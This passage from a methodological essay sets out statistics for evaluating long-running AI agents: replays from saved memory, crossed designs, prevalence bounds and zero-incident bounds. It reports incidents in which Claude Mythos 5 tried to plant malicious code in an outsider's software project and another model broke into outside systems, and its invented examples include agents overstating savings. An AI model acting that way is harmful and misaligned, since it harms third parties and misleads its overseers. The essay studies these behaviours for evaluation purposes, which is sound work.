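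To measure the long-term effect, the office could use a multiple-baseline design with four agents. Each would start the reviews on a randomly assigned date and continue them, so carryover from earlier reviews would be part of the effect, not error. If the office expects gradual improvement, it should choose a measure in advance that matches this pattern. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* correlates the data with the expected shape of the response. With four agents, however, the result would reach the 5% level only if the actual assignment fitted the prediction better than any of the other 23 possible assignments.

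### Existing experiments on AI agents

There appear to be no published reversal, multiple-baseline or N-of-1 experiments on a persistent AI agent. Single-case studies that involve language models have used them as part of the treatment or to judge data. The cases in *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills*, by Hoff, Grünke and colleagues, were students with learning disabilities, and the study tested whether feedback from ChatGPT helped them. In *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs*, Claude judged 80 simulated AB graphs and did worse when the data had a trend or varied a lot.

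Researchers who compare conditions in AI agents usually start a new session for each trial, which prevents carryover between conditions but means they are no longer studying a long-running agent. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. Once a model had tried at least five times and its output had become unusually erratic, the researchers sent it one of six messages, such as a technical notice or a reassuring one. They ran every task with all six messages in separate episodes, 300 in total, whereas a clinician comparing six treatments in one patient would have to give them in turn.

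Two other studies show how to isolate the effect of memory. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), every trial was a fresh session with one question and the same ten search results. Only the contents of the memory differed, and the agent couldn't change them. *The Memory Trap* (2026) first had agents write notes about a user, then loaded those notes into later tasks without giving the agents a tool to edit them. Either method could test whether the purchasing agent's review notes are enough to keep its reports accurate after the reviews stop.

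The closest published work on a single long-running agent is a case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar, 2026), in which one agent ran about a hundred experiments in sequence to improve an image-recognition model. The agent made rapid progress at first, then tried several dozen ideas with little gain, and recovered after Safdar expanded what it could do. Safdar credits the recovery to this change because the agent's underlying model stayed the same.

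It is plausible that the new tools caused the agent's recovery, but the study never returned to an earlier condition, so the effect could be observed only once. The agent might have found a better idea soon anyway. Taking the tools away for ten experiments and then restoring them would have been a stronger test. But the agent would have kept what it had discovered with them, so its progress might not have slowed even if the tools had caused the recovery.

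## Fresh starts and replays of the same agent

An operator who keeps an agent's files can come close to rerunning a past period, which a biologist studying a lake can't do. The operator can either start a new copy with an empty memory or load the memory as it was just before something went wrong.

### 60,000 attempts at a coding test

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much fresh starts differ on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 programming tasks that Qiu also used. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations through all the tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

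Each pass through the 500 tasks gives one score. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often report gains of two or three points after a single pass, which luck alone could produce. With the typical spread in this study, a researcher would need about 9 passes per agent to detect a 2-point gain reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

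Some of this randomness is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, even though a model at temperature 0 should always pick the most likely token and so produce identical runs. Tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and they can change which token is most likely.

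Runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one task at temperature 0, two runs of another model matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

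Most early differences in wording are presumably harmless, and one example can't show how often they decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences. The wide spread between runs in the simulated weeks of *ReLiveGym* fits that expectation.

### What fresh starts measure and miss

A range of 2 to 6 points makes agents look more consistent than they are. Every task began afresh, so each score is an average over 500 short-lived agents, and most of their luck cancels out. Luck mattered much more on single tasks. DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate harness solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of tasks it would succeed in some attempts and fail in others.

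The scores also give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in results was due to chance. This agent's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tasks are independent, the average variance between attempts at the same task is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance of a yes-or-no result at 34.4% is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. Chance therefore accounts for about half of the total variance, and differences between tasks account for the rest.

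For a long-running agent, the equivalent experiment is to start several copies and let each one work for weeks. The spread of their rates would show the between-agent variance, including any from path dependence. The copies could also be used to answer the AI Village's question of whether a fresh Gemini would blame its misclicks on bugs.

Short restarts miss the effects of a long memory. Both harnesses in the coding study kept the whole conversation in context without summarising it, and nothing carried over from one task to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of summarising to future work. Running every copy for months may be too slow or expensive. Starting each copy from a saved memory avoids the wait, because that memory already contains months of notes.

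### Replaying the July incident

To replay an event, a researcher loads the agent's state from before the event, lets a copy continue from there, and repeats this many times. The share of copies that do the same thing is an estimate of how likely the event was from that point.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. It had given agents a practice hacking challenge under conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. In its reasoning, the agent treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

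The original test already included many fresh starts. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's figures of 122 runs across several models, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). The other models took unsanctioned actions in one of their 79 runs.

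In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point in the most serious run where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They condensed the log using the original test's summarising procedure and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. Copies of the agent then resumed the task from this summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated plausible responses to their commands, so nothing reached the internet.

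The researchers also added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, such as a note that the project had no known link to the exercise. They tested ten models at nine levels of clarification, with 25 replays per level, or 225 per model. The clarifications did not make Mythos 5 less likely to continue the attack. With all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, so its true rate at that level is probably above 86%. Across all replays, the ten models continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of cases, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

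Mythos 5 continued the attack in nearly 100% of replays, so its original decision to go ahead was not a rare accident. This rate is much higher than the 21% of fresh starts that included an unsanctioned action because the replays began after the agent had prepared an attack, at a moment the researchers chose because the attack was under way. If only one new run in 50 reached such a moment, about 2% of new runs would go on to attack, even with a replay rate of 100%.

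All the replays also share one history, so a thousand more would give a more precise rate for that moment but no information about other moments. To test other situations, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated procedure to write 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% of 300 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of 500, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

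Mythos 5 had five runs on each of the 100 scenarios. The margin of error on its 60% rate is about 4 points if the runs of a scenario are independent, and about 10 points if the scenario completely determines the outcome. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is far larger than either margin. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, so the rates may not apply to other work.

### A model that stopped once

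Replays can also show that good behaviour was lucky. In one incident from Anthropic's own security tests, an internal research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original log would probably have concluded that the model stops when it realises its target is real.

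The agent might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 43% of copies would have stopped after 100 actions and 90% after 400. But if a copy that continues once is likely to keep continuing, many copies might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer replays would help settle it.

### Changing one fact

A researcher can test a suspected cause by changing one detail of the saved state and comparing replays from the original and changed versions. The copies are identical until the change, and each runs from only one version, so differences between agents and carryover from one version to the other cannot explain the result.

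The research model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real. Inserting neutral text raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the interruption itself may have had some effect. The 100% stopping rate should therefore be compared with the 14%.

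Detecting a large effect takes few replays. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to Mythos 5's summary stating that the outsiders were real and that it must not attack them. Mythos 5 then continued in 3 of 25 replays, compared with 25 of 25 without that section. Distinguishing a rate of 5.5% from zero takes roughly 150 replays of each version.

Järviniemi and colleagues also used copies to compare the model's actions with its answers to questions. Starting from the same summaries, they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, yet copies that resumed the task attacked anyway. Asking an agent about an action is therefore a poor substitute for replaying the situation. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the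 question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models instead of six.

The effect of a change can depend on when it is made. In replays of a separate Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. A researcher who tested only one position could conclude that the reminder nearly always works or that it usually fails, depending on the position.

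### Why a replay can differ from the event

A model may recognise that it is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replays. An agent that thinks its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in a real deployment.

An agent can also attack less often because it suspects a test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of the scenario runs, while newer Claude models suspected one much more often and attacked much less. Better training may have improved the newer models, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Either explanation could account for the absence of attacks by Opus 5.5.

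The outside world has usually changed too. The researchers couldn't involve the real maintainer again, so their simulator had to invent responses consistent with the original log. Replaying a purchasing agent would raise the same problem. The office could give copies of the agent the suppliers' old emails, but these would be useless once a copy asked a question the original agent hadn't.

The saved state may also be incomplete. AISI's replays began from an edited summary, and summarising can itself change how a model responds. Anthropic paused the log of its own Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged this possibility just before the harness summarised the conversation for the second time, but did so about 40% of the time just afterwards.

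An operator can check for such problems by replaying ordinary moments whose outcomes are already in the log. Suppose the operator picks 50 purchases at random and replays each one many times. If the copies overstate the saving 20% of the time on average, the original agent should have overstated it in about 10 of the 50. If it did so in 25, the replays are probably missing something important.

### Separating the model, the memory and chance

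AISI's replays of the incident all began from the same history, and an agent started fresh has no history. A crossed design pairs each of several models with each of several saved memories and starts more than one copy of each pair.

Suppose four purchasing agents have worked in separate offices for six months. An auditor copies their four memories, loads each one into three different models, and starts two copies of every combination, 24 in total. Each copy handles the same 100 simulated purchases, none of which has a discount. The table shows invented results for how many savings each copy overstated.

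| | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 | Memory 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8, 4 | 4, 8 | 11, 5 | 9, 15 | 8 |
| Model B | 1, 3 | 11, 7 | 8, 14 | 21, 15 | 10 |
| Model C | 8, 6 | 6, 12 | 13, 9 | 18, 24 | 12 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 10 |

Two copies in the same cell have the same model, memory and purchases, so any difference between them is due to chance. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, and this variance averages 12 over the twelve cells.

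The four memory averages have a variance of 26. Each covers six copies, so chance alone would give them a variance of 12/6, or 2. The other 24 is the estimated variance due to memory. The three model averages have a variance of 4. Each covers eight copies, so chance would contribute 12/8, or 1.5, which leaves an estimated 2.5 for the model. Adding these two estimates to the chance variance of 12 for a single copy gives a total of 38.5. Memory accounts for about 62% of that total, chance for 31% and the model for 6%.

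A memory might also affect one model more than another. To check, the auditor predicts each cell by adding its row and column averages and subtracting the overall average. The prediction for model A with memory 1 is 8 + 5 − 10 = 3, but its two copies averaged 6. With the usual correction for the averages already estimated, the variance of these gaps is 6. Chance alone would give averages of two copies a variance of 12/2 = 6, so there is no sign of such an effect.

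If the fourth office's agent ran on model C, the office would see a rate of about 21% in the agent's log but couldn't tell from the log whether the model or the notes were responsible. In the crossed experiment, model C overstates only 7% of savings with the first office's notes, while model A overstates 12% with the fourth office's notes. The office should probably clean up its agent's notes before it pays for a new model.

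These estimates are less precise than 24 copies might suggest, because there are only four histories. By the same calculation as for four agents, the true standard deviation between memories could be from about 3 to 19 points. Only memories from additional long-running agents would narrow that range much.

AISI's 100 scenarios come close to a crossed design, since every model received the same scenarios several times. Repetitions varied from two to five per scenario, which makes simple averages like those above less suitable. AISI has released a framework, HiBayES, for modelling evaluations with this layered structure. However, AISI's scenarios began with invented summaries, so they can't show how much real memories from different agents vary.

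In a crossed design, an effect of the model can also be mistaken for an effect of the memory. If all four offices used model A for those six months, model A wrote all the notes. Model C might write worse ones, perhaps recording inflated prices more often, but the experiment wouldn't show this because model C only read notes that model A had written. To measure that effect, the company would have to start several fresh agents on each model and let them build their own memories for six months.

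## Generalising from a few agents to others of their kind

Most operators won't run dozens of fresh copies for months, so they have to decide how much they can infer about the rest from two or three agents. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long argued about the same question, because some of their experiments use only a few people or monkeys.

### The case for small samples

In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly people forget, using himself as the only participant, and his results have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, use this example to defend studies that test a few people very thoroughly. They treat each participant as a replication of the whole experiment, so if three people show the same pattern, the study has found it three times. Papers in vision science often report only two or three observers, and Smith and Little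 see no sign there of the failed replications that have troubled social psychology.

They also simulated an experiment with four participants, each with 400 response times in every condition. Tests on single participants detected the effect under study more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A test on the group average did about as well when all four had the effect, but its success rate fell to about 30% when even one did not.

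An average may also not describe any member of the group. If each person learns a task in one sudden jump, but at a different moment, the average learning curve rises smoothly. Likewise, if each of 20 agents abruptly stops overstating its savings after writing a useful note, but at a different time, their average will look like gradual improvement.

The main counterargument is that small studies usually miss real effects. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* adds that they find one only when the effect in the sample happens to be larger than the true effect. This objection applies to averages across people, but Smith and Little are mostly interested in effects within each person.

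Their defence is convincing for vision science, partly because vision scientists' methods keep the differences between people small. They measure physical quantities such as contrast, use practised observers, and often adjust the stimuli to each person's sensitivity. Copies of an agent probably also differ little in basic abilities, such as reading an invoice. But they may differ much more in habits that develop through their notes, so agreement between two or three copies is less reassuring for those habits.

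### Claims about two monkeys and claims about all monkeys

Fries and Maris (2021) argue in *What to do if N is two?* that a second monkey adds very little, despite a saying among neuroscientists who record from monkeys: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth."

Suppose a researcher records 60 neurons in one monkey and 40 in another, then runs a single test on all 100. The result applies to the neurons of those two monkeys. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect analysis, because it takes the two animals as given. To draw a conclusion about monkeys in general, the researcher must average the neurons within each monkey and treat each average as one data point, which is a random-effect analysis.

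With two animals, a random-effect test almost never reaches significance. In Fries and Maris's example, both animals' neurons fire at 10 pulses per second in the first condition. In the second, one animal's rate rises to 20, an increase of 100%. The t-test is significant only if the other animal's increase is between roughly 85% and 115%. If its rate tripled, the evidence for an increase would seem stronger, but the result would not be significant because the two animals would differ too much.

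An auditor with two agents has the same choice, and it is again a mistake to pool their sessions and then write about "the model". In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni argues more generally that a claim made in words has to match the claim tested statistically.

Fries and Maris conclude that journals should routinely accept studies of one animal, provided the researchers limit their claims to that animal. One animal is enough to show that an effect exists. For example, they suggest that nobody would insist on a second talking dog before accepting that a dog can talk.

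### How common a trait must be

Seeing the same trait in several agents does tell us something about how common it is. Suppose a share p of all copies would develop a certain habit. If an auditor picks J copies at random, the probability that all of them develop it is p multiplied by itself J times, or p^J. If p is 10%, two copies would both have the habit only 1% of the time, so finding it in both would be surprising. The 95% lower bound is the share at which this probability is exactly 5%:

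p^J = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/J)

For two agents this is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. For three it is the cube root, or 37%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can tell for certain whether an agent has the habit. Fries and Maris use a more cautious version, in which a significance test on each agent's own record decides. If a copy without the habit still has a 5% chance of passing the test, the bound comes from

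(0.05 + 0.95p)^J = 0.05

| Agents tested, all with the trait | Lower bound if the trait is certain | Lower bound with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

Fries and Maris consider a bound below 50% too low to be useful, so they would want at least five animals.

The false-positive rate matters more for agents because autocorrelation can raise it to about 26%, as in the before-and-after comparisons earlier. Two agents without the habit would then both test positive about 7% of the time. Since this is more than 5%, finding the habit in both agents would give no lower bound on how common it is.

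Whether 22% is useful also depends on the trait. A company that plans to run 100 copies and sees serious misconduct in both of its trial agents should expect at least 22 bad copies, which is probably enough reason to stop. But if both trial agents are honest, up to 78 of the copies could still be dishonest under the same bound.

### Two monkeys or three

In *The statistical power of three monkeys*, Laurens (2022) defends the tradition of using a second animal. Laurens assumes that most animals give the same "representative" result and that a minority are outliers, perhaps because of unusual anatomy or a misplaced electrode. The researcher tests M animals and accepts a result if at least N of them show it. This procedure can fail by accepting an outlier's result or by reaching no conclusion.

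The table shows the probabilities for two of Laurens's examples. In the first, 90% of animals are representative and the other 10% all give the same wrong result. In the second, 80% are representative, and three different wrong results occur in 10%, 5% and 5% of animals.

| Rule | Wrong, first example | No conclusion, first example | Wrong, second example | No conclusion, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
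| One animal | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Two out of two | 1% | 18% | 1.5% | 34.5% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

A second animal reduces errors a great deal, because two outliers rarely agree. A third makes the study much more likely to reach a conclusion. Laurens notes that a researcher can test the third animal only if the first two disagree, which keeps the error rates the same and uses fewer animals. For agents that need months to develop their habits, starting all three at once would be quicker.

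Laurens accepts the mathematics of the prevalence bound but thinks the 22% from two animals is a real improvement on the 5% from one. On this view, a second animal is useful because it can rule out a freak result, even if it can't show that the result is typical.

This seems right, but the low error rates depend on assuming that 80% or 90% of animals are alike. If 30% of an agent's copies develop a habit, a sample of three will include at least two with the habit about 22% of the time, and the habit will then wrongly be counted as typical under the two-out-of-three rule. Nobody has shown that habits formed through memory follow Laurens's pattern of one common type and a few rare outliers. Fries and Maris's bound doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the safer choice for a new kind of agent.

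### The Bayesian version

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, estimate the share of a population with a trait, starting by default from a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. If all J observed agents show the trait, and ignoring false positives, the probability that the true share is below x is x^(J+1). The 95% lower bound is then 0.05^(1/(J+1)), which is 37% for two agents. The uniform prior raises the bound by exactly as much as one more agent with the trait would.

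It also gives an 88% probability that most copies have the trait. A more sceptical prior might be a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, under which most habits are rare and the average habit is shared by 10% of copies. With that prior, observing the same two agents would give only a 3% probability that most copies have the trait.

The method works better with larger samples, where the prior matters less. If 24 of 30 participants show an effect and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, the estimated share of the population with the effect is 79%, with a 96% interval from 61% to 91%. The method can also reveal effects that an average would hide. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, the true average effect was zero, but 32 of 50 participants had a detectable effect, some positive and some negative. An honesty instruction could make some agents more truthful and others less so. *Within-participant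 statistics for cognitive science* suggests applying the method directly to artificial neural networks.

Ince and colleagues overstate one argument for testing individuals. They describe a simulated study of 50 people in which the average effect has a p-value of 0.008, and say that a significant result in two out of five people would be stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.0012. But the probability of two or more false positives among five people is 0.023, so that result would be weaker evidence than the larger study gives. The figure of 0.0012 is the probability of three or more, so their argument holds for three out of five. Even then, the p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that nobody has the effect, and doesn't show that the effect is common.

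### Which copies the sample represents

All these calculations assume that the agents are a random, independent sample of the population, which animal researchers rarely have. *Replication and Reproducibility in Primate Cognition Research* points out that many wild primates are not used to humans and many captive facilities do not prioritise research, so only some known populations are available for study.

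A company that runs 300 purchasing agents can pick three at random, or start new copies and assign them to offices at random. Researchers, however, often study whichever agents someone is willing to share. Two agents from one enthusiastic office may have the same habit because they have the same manager, in which case they are closer to one observation than two. Observing the same agents for more sessions can't fix this. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where repeated attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

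How the auditor chose the trait also matters. Suppose the auditor notices a strange habit in one agent, then checks a second agent and finds it there too. The first agent can't count as a test, because the auditor only thought to look for the habit after seeing it there. Only the second agent counts, so the lower bound falls from 22% to 5%.

### Variation within and between individuals

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that patterns found by comparing people need not hold for changes in one person over time. The two kinds of pattern are sure to match only if the process is ergodic, which requires that everyone follow the same statistical rules and that those rules stay constant over time. Human behaviour usually meets neither condition.

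In 2018, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus compared statistics across people with statistics for each person over time, using six studies that measured the same people repeatedly. The averages agreed fairly well, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. A researcher who used the group variance to predict how much one person varies would therefore be far too confident.

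The relationship between two behaviours within a single agent can even be the reverse of the relationship across agents. Suppose three purchasing agents write reports averaging 100, 200 and 300 words, and overstate their savings in 12%, 8% and 4% of sessions. The agents that write longer reports overstate less often. Yet each agent might write its longest reports when it has found no discount and is making one up. An auditor who had studied only one agent would be right to treat long reports as a warning sign in that agent's sessions, but wrong to use the same rule to choose between agents.

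One agent can reveal only a limited amount about its model's character. When psychologists call someone conscientious, they are comparing that person with other people. One agent's record can show that the agent checks invoices less carefully near a deadline, but not whether it is careless compared with other copies, or whether careless copies also tend to be dishonest.

Even data from many agents can mislead about which traits go together. Smith and Little describe research on three biases in how people choose between products. All three appeared in group averages, but no single person showed all three at once. Likewise, a model could seem both boastful and careless on average because some copies are boastful and others are careless.

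### Whether shared weights make one agent enough

Two fresh copies of an agent start out identical, unlike two monkeys, which have different genes and different lives. If the copies also get the same task, every possible response is equally likely from both. Someone could therefore argue that studying one copy is enough to draw conclusions about all of them.

A thousand first sessions, each from a fresh copy of an agent, give the same information as a thousand sessions from one agent whose memory the operator erases each time. Neuroscientists cannot copy or reset their subjects like this. Milletarì and Kundu rely on this equivalence when they assume a fixed model, harness and environment and treat repeated attempts at a task as independent draws with one fixed probability of success.

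The argument weakens once the copies accumulate different memories. The weights determine how an agent responds to a given input, but its notes are part of that input. In the study by Dabas and colleagues, irrelevant preferences in memory changed how often agents chose bad tool settings. Differences in tools and in the behaviour users reward can also matter. In Emergence World, three agents on the same Gemini model broke the rules at very different rates, although their roles differed too.

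How well one agent represents others of its kind depends on what share of habits come from the weights alone. Suppose that, in a long list of possible habits, one in 50 comes from the weights and appears in every copy of the model. The rest come from an agent's history, and each appears in one copy in ten. If one agent shows a habit from the list, the probability that the habit comes from the weights is 17%. If a second, independent copy shows it too, the probability rises to 67%, and with a third it reaches 95%. If half the listed habits came from the weights, the probability after observing one agent would be 91%.

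Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably differ between kinds of behaviour. One agent is enough only if the variance between agents is close to zero, and an operator can check this by running a few copies. The result may depend on the harness, as it did in the price task of Jin and colleagues.

### Partial pooling

An auditor with several agents can estimate each one's rate from its own sessions only, or pool all the sessions and give every agent the same rate. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. In its simplest form, the estimate for one agent is

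w × (the agent's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the group's average rate), where w = B/(B + W/K)

B is again the variance between agents, W the variance between one agent's sessions, and K its number of sessions. Suppose agents misbehave in 10% of sessions on average, and their long-run rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One agent misbehaves in 6 of its first 20 sessions, a rate of 30%. With B = 25 and W = 900, the weight w on the agent's own rate is 0.36, so the estimate of its long-run rate is about 17%. If its rate is still 30% after 500 sessions, w is 0.93 and the estimate is about 29%. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. The pull is stronger when there are few sessions because an extreme result is then probably partly luck.

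AISI's HiBayES framework fits models of this kind. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it particularly when data are scarce, for example with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared HiBayES models with other methods. When the amount of data from an agentic benchmark varied, the HiBayES estimates of the effect of extra reasoning changed about a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap.

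A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior can keep it steady at the wrong value. Data can also be scarce because there are few sessions per agent or because there are few agents. Partial pooling helps a lot when there are many agents with a few sessions each, because the other agents show how much such agents usually differ. With only two agents, the estimate of that variation depends heavily on the prior, even if each agent has thousands of sessions.

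Smith and Little also caution that these methods require an assumption about how a trait is distributed across the population. If most copies are honest and a few are very dishonest, a model that assumes a bell curve will fit poorly and may pull its estimate for a dishonest agent too far towards the average.

### How much the prior matters with two agents

HiBayES works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that estimates of p stay between 0% and 100%. The prior for the standard deviation between units is usually a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. It favours small differences, and its scale determines how small. A scale of 0.1 means the standard deviation is almost certainly below 0.3. For agents that misbehave about 10% of the time, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about one percentage point.

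With two agents, the effect of this prior is easy to calculate. Assume that their records are long enough to fix both rates almost exactly, and that the prior for the overall average is flat. The posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data, then has this median for the standard deviation between agents:

estimated standard deviation = √(observed standard deviation × prior scale)

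The data and the prior affect the estimate equally, no matter how many sessions the agents have completed. Doubling the observed difference between the agents changes the estimate exactly as much as doubling the prior scale does.

Suppose the two agents misbehave in 5% and 15% of their sessions. The observed standard deviation of their log-odds is 0.86. The table shows the results for three prior scales that Luettgau and colleagues use for differences between AI models in their examples.

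| Prior scale | Estimated standard deviation between agents | 95% range for a third agent's misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 4% to 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.5% to 38% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.5% to 63% |

An office could tolerate a third agent with a rate of 17% but not one with a rate of 63%, so its decision would depend on a software setting. The prior with the smallest scale gives a range barely wider than the gap between the two agents already observed, even though those agents differ far more than that prior predicted.

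One of the HiBayES examples has a similar mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. The prior scale for differences between the two domains was only 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The mismatch did little harm to the estimates for these domains, because each had more than a thousand questions, but it would matter much more for predicting a third.

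Luettgau and colleagues defend the use of priors on the grounds that readers can criticise a stated assumption, while the assumptions in conventional methods are often hidden. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before using it. Such a check would show that a prior scale of 0.1 makes a gap like the one between coding and reasoning practically impossible.

These are good reasons to state a prior, but they don't help an auditor choose between prior scales of 0.1 and 1. Records of earlier agents of the same kind would help, as in Qiu's method. Without them, the auditor can report the results for several priors, as in the table. Observing more agents would also bring the estimates closer together. If ten agents had the same observed standard deviation of 0.86, these scales would give estimates of about 0.5 and 0.9, compared with 0.29 and 0.92 for two agents.

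## Long records without a serious incident

Operators often have no incidents from which to estimate the rate of the worst outcomes. Suppose a purchasing agent has completed 3,000 sessions and has never paid a fraudulent supplier. Its observed rate is zero, but an agent that pays a fraudulent supplier once every 5,000 sessions on average would have a better than even chance of the same record.

### The rule of three

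If each session independently has a probability p of an incident, the probability of n sessions without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 sessions without a serious incident, the bound is 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this formula when they read of an operation with no complications. They credited it to the statistician James Hanley and recommended it for samples larger than 30.

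A bound of 0.1% may not be low enough. If a company ran 300 such agents for 3,000 sessions each, that rate would produce 900 payments to fraudsters.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the bound is also easy to misuse in comparisons. An agent with no incidents in 300 sessions has an upper bound of 1%, while an agent with two incidents in 300 has an observed rate of 0.67%. Comparing these figures favors the agent with the worse record. Adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. If none of ten kinds of incident occurs in 3,000 sessions, each kind has an upper bound of 0.1%. Those bounds add up to 1%, but the upper bound for all ten kinds combined is still 0.1%.

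A Bayesian analysis gives a distribution of plausible incident rates, but the prior strongly affects it when the data contain no incidents. The purchasing agent's chance of at least one incident in its next 3,000 sessions is 50% with a uniform prior and 29% with the Jeffreys prior, another common default. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way, and that a cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions later. For example, an office might prefer a clerk with a known fraud rate of 0.05% because the agent's bound is 0.1%, even though the agent's expected rate under the uniform prior is 0.033%. The paper recommends putting all the available information into the prior.

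### When the assumptions fail

The sessions may depend on one another. Suppose that once the agent accepts a forged supplier record, it keeps paying that supplier for 20 sessions on average. A clean record then limits the rate at which these bursts of bad payments begin to about 0.1% of sessions, but at 20 sessions per burst, the long-run share of bad sessions could be about 2%. The usual correction for effective sample size doesn't help, because a record without incidents contains no information about how long a burst would last.

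The dangerous situation may have arisen only rarely. If fraudsters approached the agent in only 12 of the 3,000 sessions, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents in those sessions is 22%.

The agent may have changed during the record. If the office installed a new model after 2,500 sessions, the new model has only 500 clean sessions, which give an upper bound of 0.6% on its incident rate. If the office assumes that the upgrade at most doubled the rate, it can also use the older sessions and lower the bound to 0.17%, but it can't confirm that assumption from the record. An office that changes models every 500 sessions can never get the bound below 0.6% without assuming something about how the models are related.

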